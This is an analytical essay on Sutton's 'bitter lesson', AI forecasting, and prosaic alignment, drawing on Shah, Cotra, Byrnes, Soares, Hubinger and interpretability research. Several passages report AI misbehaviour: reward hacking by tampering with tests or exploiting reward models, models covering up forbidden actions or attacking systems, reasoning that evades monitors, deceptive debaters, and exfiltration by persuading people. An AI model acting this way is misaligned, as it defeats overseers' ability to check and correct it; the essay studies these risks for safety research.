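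It has instead become one of AI's strongest subjects. Bigger models and more text helped, but so did reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model might attempt a problem a thousand times, with a checking program accepting five of the attempts. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to those five more likely. A company with ten times the compute can make ten times as many attempts, so it can use compute to produce more training data.

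Shah allowed for this in his note, which mentions simulation as a source of data. But the result supports Sutton at least as much, because the method consists of search and learning and uses more compute to get around a shortage of human text. Where a computer can check the answers, a shortage of data may therefore delay AI very little.

Shah's objection could matter much more where checking is slow or somebody has to judge the result. With ten times the compute, an AI that writes five-year plans for companies can write ten times as many, but it still takes five years to find out whether a plan worked.

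Shah's objection about data matters less for timelines if skills carry over from tasks that are easy to check to other work. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he had expected reinforcement learning to be necessary since at least 2019, so OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, didn't shorten his timelines. It could have turned out that the training "generalises beautifully to everything", as training models to follow instructions had, but in his view there was only some carry-over. Models later got much better at working on their own, which he attributed partly to companies starting to train for it. If skills carry over poorly, developers need new tasks and new feedback for each kind of work, which is a data bottleneck, though Shah didn't call it a data problem.

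The record of Cotra's forecast is evidence against a long delay. Astral Codex Ten finds that her date was much too late because effective compute (the amount of compute, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) grew 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold as she had expected. She was close on spending and on the price of compute. Her big mistake was about algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by about 30% a year but which roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

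By 2022, Cotra had moved her date to 2040. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of her model, it gave 2030. Shah's decision to add five to ten years for practical obstacles therefore now seems to have been an adjustment in the wrong direction.

But the growth of effective compute doesn't show that data was unimportant. If engineers remove spam and duplicates from the training text, a model can reach the same score with less compute, and a forecaster who measures only compute and scores will count this as a better algorithm. Some of the threefold yearly gain may have come from better data.

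Benchmark scores also can't settle whether data will hold AI back. Shah suggested watching for an acceleration in a combined score that he and Epoch AI had built from many benchmarks, and said in December 2025 that progress on it still looked like a straight line. But a benchmark needs tasks that somebody can score, and developers can most easily train on those same tasks. The selection effect that Shah saw in Sutton's history could therefore affect Shah's own measure.

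Long tasks are a better test. Astral Codex Ten cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, which compares AI systems by how long the tasks they can do take people. At the time, models were about to reach tasks that take a person a day, and they have since passed that point. Developers didn't need trillions of examples of day-long work to get there, so the figure of forty years of labor from everyone on Earth far overstated what training requires. Shah's question is closer to whether the same will hold for work that nobody can check quickly. He agreed with Wiblin that he would shorten his timelines sharply if models trained on one kind of practical task proved useful at quite different ones.

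## What follows for aligning AI built by known methods?

Sutton's essay is about making AI more capable, but it also gives alignment researchers a clue about which systems they will have to align. The researcher Paul Christiano had proposed prosaic alignment in 2016, more than two years before the essay. He argued that somebody might build AGI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and that this possibility deserved attention because people could start work on it straight away. The bitter lesson seems to make it more likely. The argument goes like this:

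1. General methods that scale with compute eventually beat methods built on embedded knowledge.
2. So advanced AI will probably come from scaling up search and learning.
3. So alignment researchers should work on systems of that kind.
4. So their techniques must keep working as those systems grow.

Shah's 2019 note contains only the first step. Five months later, in his forecasts for AI Impacts, he came close to the second. His figures imply a 60–80% chance that AGI, if it arrived within two decades, would come from essentially current techniques.

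The last two steps fit *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 Google DeepMind paper with Shah as lead author. Shah and his coauthors assume that developers will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. They see nothing in it that would stop AI at the human level, and they think very powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030. They therefore prefer safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, even if other approaches might one day offer stronger guarantees. They also expect people to struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they plan to have AI help.

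The inference from the first step to the second is weaker than it looks. Search and learning include learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet, but prosaic alignment depends on developers extending methods they already know, which requires something like the scaling hypothesis. The vague timing Nielsen complained about is also a problem. Suppose the first AGI were a system with extensive built-in human knowledge, and a more general system overtook it ten years later. Sutton would be right, but alignment researchers who had followed this argument would have prepared for the second system instead of the first.

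Christiano's reasoning holds up better here because it requires only a decent chance that known methods are enough. A researcher who puts that chance at 50% can experiment on those methods today, which isn't possible with an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

### What if the winning algorithm is still unknown?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training developers add. He expects someone to discover a simpler and far more powerful learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that start out random and learn. The plan for the whole brain fits in the genome, and people have used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets.

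Byrnes's view is compatible with the bitter lesson, because an algorithm that starts out random and learns nearly everything contains very little embedded knowledge. He rejects only the idea that developers already have the right algorithm.

But compute would matter much less than Sutton's essay suggests. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. He also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it might take only 0–30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. If so, progress depends mainly on finding a new idea, which is closer to Whiteson's account than to Sutton's. Techniques that alignment researchers had tested on language models might not work on the new algorithm, and they would have very little time to develop others.

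One objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, might have an elegant proof that is hard to find. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that promise enormous profits.

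Byrnes also expects language models to be only a useful tool in the search for the new algorithm, like Google or a programming library. If they instead did much of the work of inventing it, their alignment would matter a great deal, even if Byrnes is right about what comes next.

Byrnes says he might not care even if language models did make the discovery, because most alignment researchers are already working on the problems that arise before it. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. He grants he could be wrong, and he doesn't want to discourage anyone from preparing for that path. His argument is therefore a better reason to move some researchers to brain-like algorithms than to give up on prosaic alignment.

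### Does the objective or the data shape a model?

If known methods are enough, alignment researchers need to know what determines how the resulting systems behave. Shah addressed this in July 2021 in issue #156 of the Alignment Newsletter, whose main item was an essay on the scaling hypothesis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen.

Branwen argues, in Shah's summary, that predicting text well enough requires intelligence. A model that predicts text one character at a time, from a set of 64 characters, would start by guessing at random, with an error of 6 bits per character (one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss). Learning how common each character is would reduce the error to 4 or 5 bits, and learning which words exist would reduce it to 3 or 4. With grammar and some sense of meaning, the model would reach about 2. People's error is about 0.7 bits, although that figure is very uncertain.

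To get from 2 bits to 0.7, the model has to learn things like arithmetic. If a story says a man has six eggs and finds fourteen more, the model must add them to predict the total. Each such skill helps predict very few characters, so a model learns it only after it has made the easier improvements. Learning these skills takes a huge model and a huge amount of text.

A language model learns arithmetic because its training text contains sums, even though nobody tells it to. Shah concluded that the training objective, "predict the next word", has relatively little influence on how the trained system turns out, and that the dataset matters much more. He therefore doubted that people could predict much about future AI by analyzing its reward function.

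Shah called the scaling hypothesis "easily the most important hypothesis" for forecasting AI and how people will develop it. But as far as he could tell, it had mostly made short timelines more fashionable among safety researchers without changing their research much. He knew of three or four people who had switched projects because of it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the issue quoted in *How I’m thinking about GPT-N* that prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get". He had previously seen it more as a test run that would put the field in a good position to influence whatever kind of AI came next.

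A longer comment under the newsletter explains the reasoning about data. Shah almost certainly wrote it, because it elaborates on his own remark and its author was replying to someone who had asked "Rohin or anybody else" for more. Its first claim is that any competitive solution to alignment will have to involve pretraining. If developers can get strong abilities from data that costs almost nothing, a safe system has to get them in a similar way or it will fall behind, and pretraining was the only known way to do this.

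Suppose a cautious developer trains only on text that people have checked, at a cost of $1 a page. At 500 words a page, a trillion words would cost $2 billion, while a rival could use the unchecked text for almost nothing. The comment allows for one variation, in which a developer skips pretraining for the system it releases and trains that system on a second model's judgments, but the second model would then need pretraining.

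The comment also defends the claim that data matters more than the objective. Choosing an objective takes perhaps tens of bits of information, while a dataset contains millions. And even next-word prediction would probably produce an aligned model if the training data were the output of a model that was already aligned.

Counting bits is a poor measure of influence, though. It takes only one bit to reverse an objective so that training rewards wrong predictions instead of right ones, but this would completely change the result. The comment's author avoids this problem by considering only "reasonable" objectives, but that leaves open how much the choice among them matters. Another commenter pointed out that a program may be much easier to write in one programming language than in another, even if it can be written in both. Similarly, one objective might make alignment far more likely than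 another, even if both can produce an aligned model. The comment's author agreed that the argument didn't rule this out, but still believed that the objective basically didn't matter.

Shah's last claim is that a language model isn't necessarily "trying" to predict the next word. If it were, it might manipulate people into becoming more predictable. But Shah expects that training it to fill in missing words instead would have produced roughly the same model, and the two couldn't be so similar if each were pursuing its own training objective. This is only mildly reassuring. One reader pointed out, and Shah accepted, that we still have no idea what the model is trying to do, if anything, and that it could still turn against people.

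The claim about pretraining has held up well, since leading models still begin with it. The remark about reward functions now looks too strong, because developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Using a better check on the same programming problems would change only the reward, and would teach the model to write working code.

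Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also puts more of the risk in this later stage. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls estimating in early 2024 that scaling up pretraining had a 5–10% chance of causing catastrophic misalignment by itself. He put the chance that reinforcement learning would accidentally select for misaligned personas, from among the characters a pretrained model can play, at 10–15%. He also worried that rewarding models for results on long real-world tasks would select for misaligned agents. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that alignment researchers can't focus only on pretraining data.

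### Can people align systems they don't understand?

Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, accepts that scalable methods work best and considers this bad news. He thinks the lesson suggests that the fastest way to build more powerful AI will continue to reveal little about how it works. He sees little hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI without a science of artificial minds.

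Like the commenter on Shah's newsletter, Soares denies that a trained system will simply want what its training rewarded. He expects it to care about things that were merely associated with the reward. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up liking frozen ice cream and not melted ice cream.

Soares describes three obstacles to solving this. First, researchers who learn how an AI works will also see how to make it more capable, and he expects those gains to come before a solution. Second, without a mature theory, regulators won't be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Third, the solution has to work the first time an AI could seize power. He compares testing an AI before that point to making a man mock dictator of a town to see if he can be trusted with a country. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behavior there is weak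 evidence of what he would do with an army.

Soares therefore doesn't think prosaic alignment is the right response to the lesson. He would rather people stopped building such systems and looked for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers.

But Sutton's lesson is about putting human knowledge into a system, while Soares worries about getting knowledge out of one. An engineer can still study the filters that a vision network learns on its own, and Soares grants that the lesson doesn't mean there is nothing to find. One commenter also found it odd to say that AI became less of a science once there were working systems to study. The Wright brothers tested gliders, found that much of the accepted theory was wrong, and worked out how to steer once they had a good enough glider. This is a fair reply to Soares's nostalgia for early AI, but it doesn't remove his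 third obstacle, because the brothers could crash a glider and try again.

Recent work on interpretability gives Soares some support. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to fully understand how neural networks work because this proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

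Models are also becoming harder to understand from the outside. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People may therefore learn less from reading a model's reasoning as models improve.

However, Lindsey shows that partial understanding can be useful. Anthropic's researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses such tools to monitor models in production. The researchers have also investigated why models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A monitor can catch a model planning a cover-up even if nobody can explain the rest of the network.

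Soares could reply that researchers have tested these monitors only on models that people could still control, like Bob in his town. Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The evidence so far therefore supports Soares's view that a full science of AI won't arrive soon, but not his stronger view that alignment is close to hopeless without one.

### Should safety methods improve with compute?

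The conclusion of the argument from the bitter lesson to prosaic alignment is that alignment techniques should keep working as AI systems grow. Some alignment researchers go further and think safety methods should improve with more compute, as Sutton's winning methods do.

Reward models are one example. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people to compare its answers, then train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but eventually they get worse while their scores keep rising, because the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Experiments have found that the gap between score and quality is smaller with a larger reward model, so developers can use compute to reduce the problem.

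These experiments kept the chatbot the same size while the reward model grew. A company with ten times the compute would probably enlarge both, and the experiments don't show whether the reward model would then keep up with the chatbot. The researchers also measured the true quality of the answers with a large "gold" reward model instead of human judgment. A company has no such perfect judge, and if people consistently prefer flattering answers, a larger reward model will learn that preference more accurately.

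Debate is another example. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which made the better case. Each debater can point out flaws in the other's argument, so a longer debate should give the judge more reason to trust the result. But a dishonest debater might present a thousand-step argument containing one wrong step that the honest debater can't find. Extra rounds wouldn't help much if neither debater could find it. Researchers are working on versions of debate that avoid this problem, and whether debate improves with compute depends on their success.

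Both examples resemble Shah's criterion, applied to safety instead of capability. People can put their own knowledge, such as their judgments of a chatbot's answers, into a safety method as long as the method can still use more compute. Shah's 2019 note doesn't apply the criterion to safety, so this is an inference.

His remark about systems that must work now suggests that safeguards that don't scale are also useful. This too is an inference. Engineers at an AI company that releases a model next month might give it a list of forbidden commands, or require a person to approve every payment. By Shah's reasoning, they should add these rules because they help right away, but should expect to replace them.

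The comparison with ordinary products has a limit, though. The warehouse's speech recognizer would still understand the same forty words in ten years, even if better recognizers were available. But a list of forbidden commands becomes less effective as the model improves, because a more capable model can write a program that does the same damage without using any of those commands. The engineers would therefore have to replace the list before it failed, and they might not know when it would fail.

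Simple hand-built safeguards should last longer when they limit what a model has access to than when they require engineers to anticipate everything it might try. A model on a computer with no network connection can't send a file to the internet, whatever commands it runs. It might still persuade somebody to carry the file out, but that is harder than finding a command the engineers forgot to forbid.
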